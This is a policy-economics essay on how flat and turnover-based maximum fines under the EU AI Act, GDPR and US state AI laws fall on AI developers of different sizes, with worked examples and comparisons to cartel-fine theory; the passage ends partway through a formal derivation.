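# How the design of fines affects which firms build advanced AI

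## Why might the form of a fine decide who builds advanced AI?

Laws on artificial intelligence and personal data usually set a maximum fine for a breach, though the fine a firm receives may be far lower. A flat maximum is the same sum for every firm. A turnover-based maximum is a percentage of the firm's turnover, its total sales revenue in a year. Some laws contain both and apply whichever is higher, or whichever is lower. AI developers range from start-ups with a handful of customers to some of the largest companies in the world, so the form of the maximum greatly affects how much each stands to lose.

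Take two developers that commit the same breach: each withholds safety documents that a regulator has asked for. One is a large group with a turnover of €100 billion. The other is a start-up with a turnover of €10 million. Under a flat maximum of €15 million, the group risks 0.015% of its turnover, or about eighty minutes of sales. The start-up risks a year and a half of sales and would probably have to close. Under a turnover-based maximum of 3%, both risk eleven days of sales, which comes to €3 billion for the group and €300,000 for the start-up. Replacing the flat maximum with the percentage therefore multiplies the group's maximum by 200 and divides the start-up's by 50. (Both figures come from the EU's AI Act, which for general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to do many different tasks, applies whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.)

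California set a flat maximum in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits the penalty to $1 million per violation and applies it only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million a year. The start-up in the example would owe nothing, while a firm just above the threshold would risk 0.2% of its revenue for each violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, instead tied penalties to the cost of computing power, with a limit of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

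How much a fine changes a firm's conduct depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that a regulator or court imposes it. If the group's managers see one chance in fifty of a €3 billion fine, their expected penalty is €60 million. At the same odds, the start-up's expected penalty is €6,000. Economists compare the expected penalty with the cost of care, which is what a firm spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. Examples of care include testing a model for another month and turning away a customer whose plans look dangerous. Managers who think only of money will stop adding care when another euro of it reduces the expected penalty by less than a euro.

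Regulators need not impose the maximum fine. Under *Chapter XII* of the AI Act, national authorities setting a fine consider the gravity of the breach, the damage it caused, and the firm's cooperation, size, turnover and market share. They may therefore impose many small fines even when the maximum is large.

A fine's effect also depends on whether the firm can pay it. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they invested. If the start-up holds €4 million and owes €15 million, its creditors share the €4 million and the owners don't have to cover the rest. A firm is judgment-proof when it holds too few assets to pay in full for the harm it may cause. In the standard illustration, from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci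 and Mangan, distinguishes being unable to pay from not being caught, although in both cases the wrongdoer expects to escape part of the bill and may take less care. Better inspection helps catch firms that hide, but it doesn't solve the problem of firms that can't pay.

### Fines, damages and the cost of complying

A fine is one of the costs that regulation and the courts can impose on a developer. It punishes the breach of a rule whether or not anyone was harmed, so a large developer in California can owe a penalty just for failing to publish its safety framework. The money goes to the public budget rather than to any victim. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, fines that the EU's AI Office collects under its new powers go into the Union's general budget, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

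Damages compensate the people a firm has harmed, so their amount depends on the harm. A fine can be far smaller. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Its maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, a thousandth of that property damage threshold. The penalty is not meant to compensate victims, who would have to sue under other law.

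In the EU, the main change to that other law is the new Product Liability Directive. According to a European Parliament summary, it counts software as a product, covers damage to natural persons, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries without proof of fault, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that this liability does not cover money the agent loses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

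Compliance costs are what a law-abiding developer spends on documents, tests, audits and staff. They arrive before any breach, and part of them is fixed: a risk assessment does not become a thousand times cheaper because the firm is a thousand times smaller. This is the usual complaint of small companies. In ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), the trade group recalls its members' concern that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were disproportionate for small firms. Legislators answered in part with a simplified form for technical documentation. That form makes compliance cheaper and leaves the maximum fine exactly where it was. (They also softened some of the fines, through a separate clause.)

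Arguments about fines go wrong when they use evidence about one cost of regulation to make a point about another. Suppose paperwork drives small developers out of the European market after the AI Act takes effect. The turnover-based maximum fine would not be the cause, and replacing it with a flat maximum of €15 million would give the remaining small developers a new reason to leave.

Whether a small developer can pay depends on the kind of penalty. If the start-up's model causes €500 million of damage, the start-up cannot compensate the victims or pay a €15 million fine, but it can very probably pay a turnover-based fine of €300,000. The judgment-proof problem therefore applies fully to damages and to a high flat maximum, while a purely turnover-based fine largely avoids it by shrinking with the firm. But a fine the start-up can afford may be trivial compared with the harm.

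*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) divides AI's judgment-proof problem into two failures: firms have too little reason to avoid harms they could never pay for, and victims go without full compensation. Higher fines can deter at least the firms that have the money to pay them. But fines don't compensate victims, and a large fine on a financially weak firm could leave less for victims to claim.

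### Developers just behind the leaders

The form of the maximum fine matters most for firms that are not giants but could still cause harm. A frontier-adjacent developer is not one of the few leading developers, but its models are close to the strongest ones or are built by modifying strong ones. The term has no legal standing, but California's legislators had such firms in mind when they wrote SB 53. They wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they also recorded that those companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. Four types of firm fit the description, and a fine affects each differently.

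Some AI developers are well-funded laboratories with little revenue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives figures from around the first half of 2025 for the start-up Imbue, which had revenue below $10 million and a valuation of about $1 billion. A maximum fine of 3% of turnover would have been less than $300,000, under one three-thousandth of that valuation. Such a laboratory runs mainly on investors' money, which doesn't count as turnover. A penalty tied to computing costs, like the one in SB 1047, would be far more effective against it.

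Other firms fine-tune models that someone else trained, which means they train them further, often on a narrower body of data. Such a modifier can get a very capable model for a small part of the original cost, so its turnover and assets may bear no relation to what the model can do. SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that makes a model a frontier model, but a modifier with revenue below $500 million would still avoid the $1 million penalty. In Europe, a modifier that sells an agent under its own name takes on the no-fault liability for injuries described above.

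Publishers of open-weight models release a model's numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it, and they cannot recall copies once they are released. Some earn nothing from the release, and a fine of 3% of those earnings would be zero, so only a fixed sum would penalise them. They may not have to pay damages either. heise's *EU directive* notes that the new product liability rules exempt developers of free and open-source software created and offered outside commercial activity. By contrast, if a large technology group publishes open weights, a percentage fine would be calculated on all its turnover, including advertising and cloud services.

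Mid-sized commercial developers sell access to their own models and have turnovers in the tens or hundreds of millions. Trout put the annualised revenue of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, at about $100 million in 2025. A fine of 3% would have cost it $3 million, a painful but manageable sum, whereas a $1 billion judgment might well have bankrupted it. EU law classes some of these developers as small mid-caps, which authorities treat more leniently when setting penalties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the limits for this category as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

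The types overlap, and firms move between them quickly. By Trout's figures, the French developer Mistral had revenue of roughly $30 million and a valuation of about $6 billion. It also published open weights and sold access to models, so it fitted three of the four types. After a year of fast growth, a laboratory that a percentage fine would barely have affected can have a great deal to lose.

### What the fines might do to the industry

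One prediction is that fines will concentrate the industry, leaving a few firms with more of the market. This is easiest to see with a flat maximum, because investors would avoid a start-up that a single fine could close, while a large group could pay and keep operating. A fine set only as a percentage of turnover would tend to do the opposite, because it takes the most from the largest firms. Turnover-based fines would therefore concentrate the industry only if something else favoured large firms, such as a fixed sum that applies whenever it exceeds the percentage, or their better lawyers. If the prediction is right, the leaders' market share will grow after the fines take effect, and grow most where small firms face a high fixed sum. Closures and takeovers will also be more common among firms more exposed to fines. If they instead follow the cost of paperwork or computing power, the fines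 are not the cause.

A second school of thought expects risky work to move to firms that cannot pay for the harm it causes. A large group has assets that victims can claim and revenue that regulators can take a percentage of. Its managers might therefore drop a dangerous product, license the model to a smaller company, or put the project into a subsidiary with little money of its own. The subsidiary is less useful if the law counts affiliates' revenue, as California does for its $500 million threshold. Firms with less to lose would then take up the work. Evidence for this view would be that large developers left a dangerous activity, thinly funded ones entered it, and less care was taken with each model. If the large firms left and nobody replaced them, there would be less of the activity and the prediction would be wrong.

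Legislators expect fines to increase spending on safety. The AI Act requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a penalty dissuades only if somebody behaves differently. Evidence would support this expectation only if the firms whose maximum fine rose most increased their care more than comparable firms did, and harm became rarer or milder as a result. A bigger legal department would not count, and neither would a cancelled European launch if the developer released the same model elsewhere with no extra testing.

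These outcomes can partly coexist. Concentration requires small firms to leave an activity and the migration of risk requires them to enter it, so both cannot happen in the same activity. They could happen in related ones, though. A few groups might train the largest models while hundreds of small companies modify open-weight models. Safety spending could rise at the leading firms in either case.

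It is also possible that fines do very little. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and so has a professional interest in the question, suspects that if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident, their chief executives would carry on much as before. This suspicion rests on intuition rather than measurement, but it is a real rival explanation, since the race for market share may outweigh any current penalty. Part of the European test cannot begin yet, because the amended AI Act's core duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and nobody can be fined for breaking them before then.

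## How does the maximum fine change with the size of the developer?

The EU's AI Act contains two schedules of fines. Article 99 applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 101 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, from which companies build such systems. A company that trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it is subject to both. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened Article 99 for mid-sized firms but did not amend Article 101.

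The table gives each maximum fine in millions of euros. *T* is the firm's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, "max" means the higher of two figures, and "min" means the lower. The first three rows follow the amended Article 99 in *Chapter XII*, and the last follows the European Commission's text of Article 101.

| Breach | SME | Small mid-cap | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, Article 99(3) | min(35, 7% of *T*) | max(35, 7% of *T*) | max(35, 7% of *T*) |
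| Other listed duties, Article 99(4) | min(15, 3% of *T*) | min(15, 3% of *T*) | max(15, 3% of *T*) |
| False or incomplete information, Article 99(5) | min(7.5, 1% of *T*) | min(7.5, 1% of *T*) | max(7.5, 1% of *T*) |
| General-purpose models, Article 101 | max(15, 3% of *T*) | max(15, 3% of *T*) | max(15, 3% of *T*) |

A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Small mid-caps are the next size up, within the limits given earlier.

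The flat sum and the percentage are equal at a turnover of €500 million for prohibited practices (35 ÷ 0.07), and also for the other listed duties and general-purpose models (15 ÷ 0.03). For false information, they are equal at €750 million (7.5 ÷ 0.01). Below these turnovers, the flat sum is higher. A larger firm's maximum fine is therefore never less than the flat sum, however low its turnover, while an SME's maximum is nearly always the percentage.

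Here are the results for six imaginary developers:

| Developer | Prohibited practices | Other listed duties | False information | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SME, turnover €2m | €140,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 | €15m |
| SME, turnover €40m | €2.8m | €1.2m | €400,000 | €15m |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €100m | €35m | €3m | €1m | €15m |
| Larger firm, turnover €200m | €35m | €15m | €7.5m | €15m |
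| Larger firm, turnover €1bn | €70m | €30m | €10m | €30m |
| Group, turnover €100bn | €7bn | €3bn | €1bn | €3bn |

As a share of turnover, the maximum fines under Article 99 are highest for mid-sized firms. For a prohibited practice, both SMEs in the table and the two largest firms risk a fine of up to 7% of annual turnover. The small mid-cap risks up to 35%, and the firm with a turnover of €200 million risks up to 17.5%. Many commercial developers just behind the leaders are about that size. The amendment does not explain why small mid-caps get the lower figure for ordinary duties but not for prohibited practices. Presumably legislators thought the prohibited practices were too serious for a lower maximum.

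The amendment also extended the list of duties in Article 99(4), which affects firms that build on other companies' products. If a firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must now give that firm documentation, technical access and warnings about known failures, or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The supplier can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one. A large supplier worried about the fine may add that statement to its terms, which would leave the smaller firm without the help.

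### When a firm outgrows its size class

A developer with a balance sheet above €43 million stops being an SME and becomes a small mid-cap when its turnover passes €50 million. Its maximum fine for a prohibited practice then rises from €3.5 million to €35 million, while its maximum for other listed duties stays at €1.5 million. If its balance sheet later exceeds €129 million and its turnover passes €150 million, it stops being a small mid-cap. Its maximum for the listed duties then rises from €4.5 million to €15 million, and its maximum for false information rises from €1.5 million to €7.5 million.

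A firm with fewer than 250 staff and a balance sheet below €43 million remains an SME whatever its turnover, so growth in turnover alone does not cause these jumps. If such a firm's turnover exceeded €500 million a year, the flat €35 million would be the lower figure and would cap the fine. Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), which defines SMEs for the EU, a firm loses that status only if it exceeds the limits in two consecutive accounting periods.

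Exceeding the headcount limit can raise the maximum fine much more, because there is no alternative test a company can meet instead. AI companies often hire long before they sell much. For example, the maker of an image generator might have 240 staff and a turnover of €20 million. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibited practices have included supplying a system that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier can breach this ban unintentionally if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The company's maximum fine would be €1.4 million with 240 staff, but €35 million if it had 260 staff for two years running, which is 25 times as much and more than its turnover.

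Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade and investment agency, describes a "cliff-edge" in EU rules that can discourage firms from growing beyond SME status. It reports that the new small mid-cap category covers nearly 38,000 companies. That cliff-edge comes from compliance duties, which every growing firm must meet, whereas a higher maximum fine costs nothing to a firm that never breaks the rules and little to one that expects to escape punishment. If the developer at the €50 million turnover line expects a one-in-fifty chance of the maximum fine, losing SME status adds €630,000 to its expected penalty, or about 1.3% of its turnover. That could pay for several safety engineers, but it is a weak reason to stop growing.

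The actual fine may also change less than the maximum, since national authorities must take account of the economic viability of small mid-caps as well as SMEs. An authority that would have fined an SME €1 million can still fine it the same amount after it grows, but the firm loses the guarantee of a lower maximum. Investors may care about that loss more than managers do.

The small mid-cap limits may rise. In November 2026 the European Parliament approved limits of 1,000 staff and either €200 million of turnover or a balance sheet of €172 million for a group of other EU laws, including the data protection rules, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, still had to give its formal approval. The AI Act takes its limits from a 2025 Commission recommendation, so the higher limits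 would help AI developers only if the EU changed that recommendation or the Act.

### Can a laboratory with billions in funding count as small?

A laboratory with 120 staff, a turnover of €5 million and €2 billion in the bank would count as an SME. Its balance sheet would be more than forty times the SME limit, but a firm needs to meet only one of the two financial tests, and the laboratory's turnover is far below the €50 million limit. Its valuation doesn't matter. Its maximum fine for a prohibited practice would therefore be 7% of €5 million, or €350,000, which is less than 0.02% of its cash.

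The choice between the two tests long predates the AI industry. According to the 2003 recommendation, wholesalers and retailers naturally have higher turnovers than manufacturers, so turnover alone would be an unfair measure of size. The choice was meant to let a modest trading company with large sales keep its status. It now also benefits firms with enormous assets and hardly any sales.

The laboratory's SME status may depend on who owns it. Under the recommendation, a company that holds at least 25% of the laboratory's capital or votes without controlling it is a partner enterprise rather than a linked one, and the laboratory must add a proportional share of the partner's staff, turnover and balance sheet to its own. If a cloud-computing group with 100,000 employees buys 24% of the laboratory, the laboratory's official headcount doesn't change, but if the group buys 30%, the headcount rises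 by 30,000 and the laboratory is no longer an SME.

Venture capital firms, universities, non-profit research centres and institutional investors can hold 25% or more of a laboratory without becoming its partners, provided they have no link to it. Individuals who invest as "business angels" have the same exemption only if they put less than €1.25 million in total into the firm, which is very little for an AI laboratory. A start-up can therefore raise €2 billion from several venture funds and remain an SME, but it may lose that status if it raises the same amount from a single technology company.

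A linked enterprise is one that controls the laboratory, for instance through a majority of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or a contract that gives it a dominant influence. All its staff and sales then count as the laboratory's. This applies to a venture fund that takes a majority of the votes, and the calculation then also includes the other companies the fund controls. A firm also normally cannot qualify as an SME if public bodies together control 25% or more of it. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, complained in *Making the EU SME definition fit for SMEs* that technical provisions "artificially deprive some companies from the SME status", and it wanted them amended. The provisions could equally be criticised for letting well-funded laboratories qualify as SMEs.

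The AI Act's definition, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers only to Article 2 of the recommendation's annex, which contains the size limits. The rules on partners and linked firms are in Articles 3 to 6, so a subsidiary of a large group might argue that only its own staff and sales count. That argument is probably wrong, because Articles 3 to 6 explain how to calculate the figures in Article 2, and the amending regulation's preamble describes the definition as the one in the whole annex.

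### General-purpose models

SMEs are not entitled to a lower maximum fine for breaches involving general-purpose models. A developer with an annual turnover of €2 million risks a fine of up to €60,000 for breaking a duty listed in Article 99(4), but up to €15 million for breaking a duty on general-purpose models, which is 250 times as much and equal to seven and a half years of sales. The Commission has been able to impose fines for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after most other penalties under the Act took effect, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024).

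The difference is greatest for false information. Suppose the same developer sells a chatbot built on its own model. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises both the chatbot and the model. If the developer misleads the office in reply to a request about the chatbot, the maximum fine is 1% of its turnover, or €20,000. If the request is about the model, the maximum is €15 million. The same engineers would probably draft both replies, so the developer might not notice which kind of request it was answering.

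Small firms have some protection under Article 101, because the Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent conduct and must keep the fine proportionate. A fine of seven years' sales for a minor lapse would be hard to defend before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. But unlike Article 99, which applies to national authorities, Article 101 does not require the Commission to consider the developer's size or economic viability, so a small developer has to rely on the Commission's judgment and perhaps later on the Court's.

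The lack of relief makes more sense for the laboratory with €2 billion in the bank. Under Article 101, it could be fined up to €15 million, which is three times its turnover but less than 1% of its cash. The flat sum thus prevents low sales from reducing the maximum fine for a rich laboratory. Legislators could have done this without exposing poor laboratories to the same fine, for example by giving the lower figure only to firms below both the turnover limit and the balance sheet limit.

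A company that modifies someone else's model is subject to Article 101 only if it legally counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. If it only builds a product on the model, Article 99 applies and an SME gets the lower figure. A small company's maximum fine can therefore depend far more on the legal category of its work than on its turnover.

The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office charge daily penalties to make a firm cooperate with an investigation or correct an AI system. These may reach 5% of average daily turnover per day of delay, which is about €270 for the developer with a turnover of €2 million and nearly €14 million for a group with a turnover of €100 billion. The cap has no fixed-euro alternative, so it is always proportional to turnover. At the full rate, a firm that refused to comply for 219 days would owe 3% of its annual turnover. Article 101 also mentions periodic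 penalties for general-purpose models but sets no rate for them.

### Whose turnover counts in a group

The size of a turnover-based maximum fine depends on whose turnover is used. If a large group trains its models in a subsidiary with few customers of its own, 3% of the subsidiary's turnover might be trivial, while 3% of the group's might be billions.

The Court of Justice settled the question for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, in two cases about companies that allegedly kept personal data for too long. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), which concerned a German landlord, the Court held that, for the maximum fine, "undertaking" means an economic unit that may consist of several companies, as it does in competition law. *ILVA* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that belonged to a larger group. Prosecutors had asked for a fine of 1.5 million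 kroner, based partly on the group's turnover, but the trial court looked only at the chain and imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice ruled that the maximum depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, and that a court setting the actual fine should also consider the undertaking's real economic capacity, the gravity of the breach and other circumstances.

Neither judgment concerned the AI Act, but Article 99 also uses the term "undertaking". If "the offender is an undertaking", the percentage applies to that undertaking's worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendment supports the same reading because it refers elsewhere in the Act to several providers "forming part of the same undertaking", which implies that an undertaking can contain more than one company. A group that moves a risky chatbot into a small subsidiary should therefore expect regulators to calculate the maximum fine on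 the whole group's sales. The subsidiary would normally not count as an SME either, because of the rule on linked firms.

Article 101 is less clear about whose turnover counts. It limits fines on providers of general-purpose models to 3% of "their" worldwide turnover and does not contain the word "undertaking". A provider is a person, authority, agency or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On a literal reading, the percentage applies only to the turnover of the company that offers the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for these fines, including deadlines and access to documents, but has no rule on whose turnover to use.

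Suppose a group with a turnover of €100 billion offers its model through a subsidiary with a turnover of €20 million. On the literal reading, only the subsidiary's turnover counts. Since 3% of that is €600,000, the flat sum applies and the maximum fine is €15 million. If the group's turnover counts, the maximum is €3 billion.

Lawyers for the group could point out that legislators used "undertaking" in Article 99 but not in Article 101, and argue that courts should not stretch the wording of a penalty. The Commission could answer that these fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A maximum that a group can cut by 99.5% with an internal reorganisation is hardly dissuasive. The Commission's answer seems stronger, given how the Court has treated data protection fines, but the group would have a serious case. An independent laboratory would gain nothing from the literal reading,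 because it has no parent company whose sales it could leave out.

### How other laws treat size

Other countries and American states have chosen quite different combinations of flat sums and percentages. The table below covers the GDPR, China's Personal Information Protection Law, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, and the two main American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The figures for the data laws are from the texts as originally enacted.

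| Law | Highest maximum fine | How the firm's size matters |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2016 | €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (€10m or 2% for lesser breaches) | The flat sum applies below a turnover of €500m, to SMEs as well |
| China, 2021 | 50m yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, in serious cases | The percentage can far exceed the flat sum for a large firm |
| India, 2023 | 2.5bn rupees, for failing to protect data | Same maximum for every firm, but the regulator considers the likely impact of the fine |
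| South Korea, in force since January 2026 | 30m won | Same maximum for every firm |
| California, 2025 | $1m per violation | Applies only to developers with revenue above $500m |
| New York, signed in December 2025 and later amended | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | Applies only to developers with revenue above $500m |

The GDPR was the obvious model for the AI Act, and under both laws the percentage of turnover exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million. In the GDPR, the fixed amounts are €20 million and €10 million, and the corresponding percentages are 4% and 2%. But Article 83 of the GDPR has no lower maximum for SMEs. A company with a turnover of €2 million that mishandles personal data while training an AI system could in principle face a €20 million fine under the GDPR, alongside a maximum of €60,000 under Article 99(4) of the AI Act, though data protection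 authorities may not impose such large fines on small firms in practice. The AI Act's lower maximum for SMEs therefore does not cap a small developer's total exposure to fines, even within the EU.

China's law gives the flat sum and the percentage as alternatives, without the words "whichever is higher". In 2022 Chinese regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, 160 times the flat maximum, under this and other data laws. The percentage is therefore likely to apply to a large Chinese developer.

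India and South Korea both set flat maximums, but the amounts differ so much that a developer learns little from knowing that a maximum is flat. South Korea's is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which even a small start-up could pay and a large company would hardly notice. India's is 2.5 billion rupees, more than a thousand times as much. A start-up with an annual turnover of 100 million rupees would need 25 years of sales to cover it. India's regulator must consider the likely impact of a fine on the firm, so it would probably fine such a start-up much less, but this again depends on the regulator's judgment.

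The American state laws exempt smaller developers and charge the rest a flat sum. The jump at the $500 million revenue threshold resembles those in the AI Act, but it is much smaller relative to the firm, at 0.2% of revenue, or 0.6% for repeated violations in New York. Above the threshold, the maximum fine shrinks relative to revenue as the company grows. For a group with annual revenue of $100 billion, $1 million is about five minutes of sales. Fines for several violations would add up, but the group would need to commit 1,000 violations to risk 1% of its revenue.

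New York's legislature had originally passed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the bill. Even the original penalties would have been small for the largest developers. A first violation would have cost the $100 billion group at most 0.01% of its revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under Article 101 of the AI Act.

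A small developer with a turnover of €2 million that offers a general-purpose model in California, New York and the EU is therefore exempt from the state penalties, but in the EU it faces the largest maximum fine, relative to its sales, of any firm in the market.

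## Does a share of turnover match the harm a developer could do?

The standard economic rule for setting a fine ignores the offender's turnover. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the fine equals the harm the offence causes if the authorities catch every offender at no cost. If catching offenders costs money, the fine should cover that too. If the authorities catch only some offenders, the fine has to be larger. A reference text on FindLaw gives it as the harm (*h*) divided by the probability of detection (*p*), which makes the expected penalty *p* × *h*/*p*, or *h*. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it does will commit the offence only if it gains more than everyone else loses.

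Suppose two developers each release a general-purpose model without safety tests that the law requires. Each omission adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people €5 billion, so the expected harm is €50 million. If regulators discover one such breach in ten, Becker's rule requires a fine of ten times the expected harm, or €500 million. (Victims are assumed to recover nothing in court; damages would reduce the fine required.) One developer is a group with a turnover of €100 billion, so its maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is €3 billion, six times what the rule requires. The other has a turnover of €100 million, and its maximum fine is €15 million, 3% of what the rule requires.

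At the same one-in-ten odds, this is the largest expected harm that the maximum fine can match:

| Developer's turnover | Maximum fine, Article 101 | Largest expected harm it can match |
|---|---|---|
| €100m | €15m | €1.5m |
| €1bn | €30m | €3m |
| €10bn | €300m | €30m |
| €100bn | €3bn | €300m |

A fine smaller than €500 million can prevent the breach, because the developer compares the expected penalty with its own gain. If skipping the tests saves each developer €5 million, any fine above €50 million will deter a firm that thinks only of money. But the smaller developer's maximum fine is less than a third of that, so it expects to pay at most €1.5 million for a breach that saves it €5 million.

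Better detection could close this gap. If whistleblowers and inspectors raised the odds of detection to one in two, a fine of just over €10 million would be enough, which is within the smaller developer's maximum. Similarly, Spagnolo and Buccirossi find in *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers* that earlier simulations "grossly overstate" the fines needed to deter price-fixing, because they leave out how leniency programmes, which reward firms for confessing, change the odds. In Becker's theory, however, if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously, because inspectors cost money and fines merely transfer it. A legal maximum rules that policy out, so regulators have to spend more on detection instead.

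### Lessons from cartel fines

The best-developed criticism of turnover-based fines concerns cartels, groups of firms that agree on prices instead of competing. Under its 2006 guidelines, the European Commission takes up to 30% of a firm's yearly sales of the affected product, multiplies this by the number of years the firm took part, and adds 15% to 25% of a year's sales. The total cannot exceed 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover. The earlier guidelines started from a lump sum, which critics called unfair to smaller companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Guidelines for Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*. AI legislators who prefer percentages to flat sums are responding to the same complaint.

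Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, argue that percentages create unfairness of their own, partly because a maximum based on total turnover favours firms that sell only one thing. If two firms each sell €100 million of a product a year and fix its price for five years, then at 30% a year each owes €150 million, leaving out the additional amount. The firm that sells nothing else pays only €10 million, because that is its maximum fine. The other firm also sells unrelated products, so its turnover is €2 billion and its maximum is €200 million. It pays the full €150 million, fifteen times as much for the same conduct.

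The maximum would reduce the fine in this example whenever the product made up more than a fifteenth of the firm's turnover. Bos and Schinkel (2006) likewise concluded that the maximum seriously limits the Commission's fines even when the affected sales are a small part of total turnover.

AI developers differ in the same way. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026, while other developers sell only AI. Suppose a group earns €20 billion from other businesses and €500 million from its models, and a stand-alone laboratory also earns €500 million from models. If regulators count the whole group's turnover, the group's maximum fine under Article 101 is €615 million and the laboratory's is €15 million. The €600 million difference comes from the group's other businesses, and it would remain even if the two developers' models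 were equally dangerous and had the same number of users.

Bageri and colleagues ask "why for God's sake" diversified firms should face higher fines, and warn that such firms might stay out of new markets. In a summary of their article, they add that firms might split up their businesses, though they don't believe this happens often. It seems unlikely to be common in AI either. If the chance of the maximum fine were one in ten, the group in the example would reduce its expected penalty by about €60 million, or 0.3% of its turnover, by selling the AI business. The AI business would then lose a parent that can pay for its computing power. Some of a group's turnover from other businesses may also be relevant to the harm, because the group can put its model into products that millions of people already use.

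### Revenue is not profit

Firms with low profit margins also lose a larger share of their profit when fines depend on revenue. Bageri and colleagues found that, among companies the Commission had punished for price-fixing, the ratio of revenue to profit ranged from 5.8 at Nippon Electric Glass to 117.4 at Panasonic. A fine of 10% of turnover would therefore take 58% of a year's profit from the first and nearly twelve years' profit from the second. The researchers conclude that two firms with the same unlawful profit could face fines that differ by a factor of 20. But the comparison uses each company's overall profit, and a company may earn a far higher margin on a product whose price it has fixed, so the factor of 20 is better read as an illustration than as a measurement of real fines.

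Companies that resell other developers' AI models are like the low-margin manufacturers. Suppose an SME with a turnover of €40 million pays €32 million of it to the developer whose model it uses. Its maximum fine for most breaches of the AI Act is €1.2 million, which is 15% of the €8 million it keeps. For a company with the same turnover that runs its own model and keeps €30 million, the same fine would be only 4% of what it keeps.

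Bageri and colleagues also point out that industries with high research costs pay more relative to their profits. Some AI developers spend so much on training that they have large revenues and no profit. Suppose one developer has a turnover of €2 billion and loses €3 billion a year, while another has a turnover of €500 million and makes a profit of €150 million. Each can save €5 million by skipping the same tests. The loss-making developer's maximum fine is €60 million, and a one-in-ten chance of paying it makes the expected penalty €6 million, just enough to deter it. The profitable developer's maximum is €15 million, so at the same odds its expected penalty is €1.5 million and it skips the tests.

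The difference may matter little to the loss-making developer, since €60 million is about a week of its losses, which its investors already cover. But a fine based on total profit would be worse, because this developer would pay nothing. Economists who want fines based on profit mean the profit from the breach, which can be €5 million even in a year when the developer loses billions.

### How a fine can change the conduct it fails to stop

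A fine on revenue can also make a cartel that goes ahead anyway more harmful. Let *R*(*Q*) be the cartel's revenue when it sells *Q* units, *c* the cost of each unit, β the probability that an authority catches and fines it, and φ the share of revenue that the fine takes. If the authority acts only after the cartel has run its course, the expected profit is

*R*(*Q*) − *cQ* − βφ*R*(*Q*).

The cartel does best when the revenue from one more unit equals *c*/(1 − βφ). Without a fine, it would sell until that revenue fell to *c*. The fine works like an increase in the cost of each unit, so the cartel sells less at a higher price. A fine on profit would take the same fraction of the profit at every price, so it would not change the best price.

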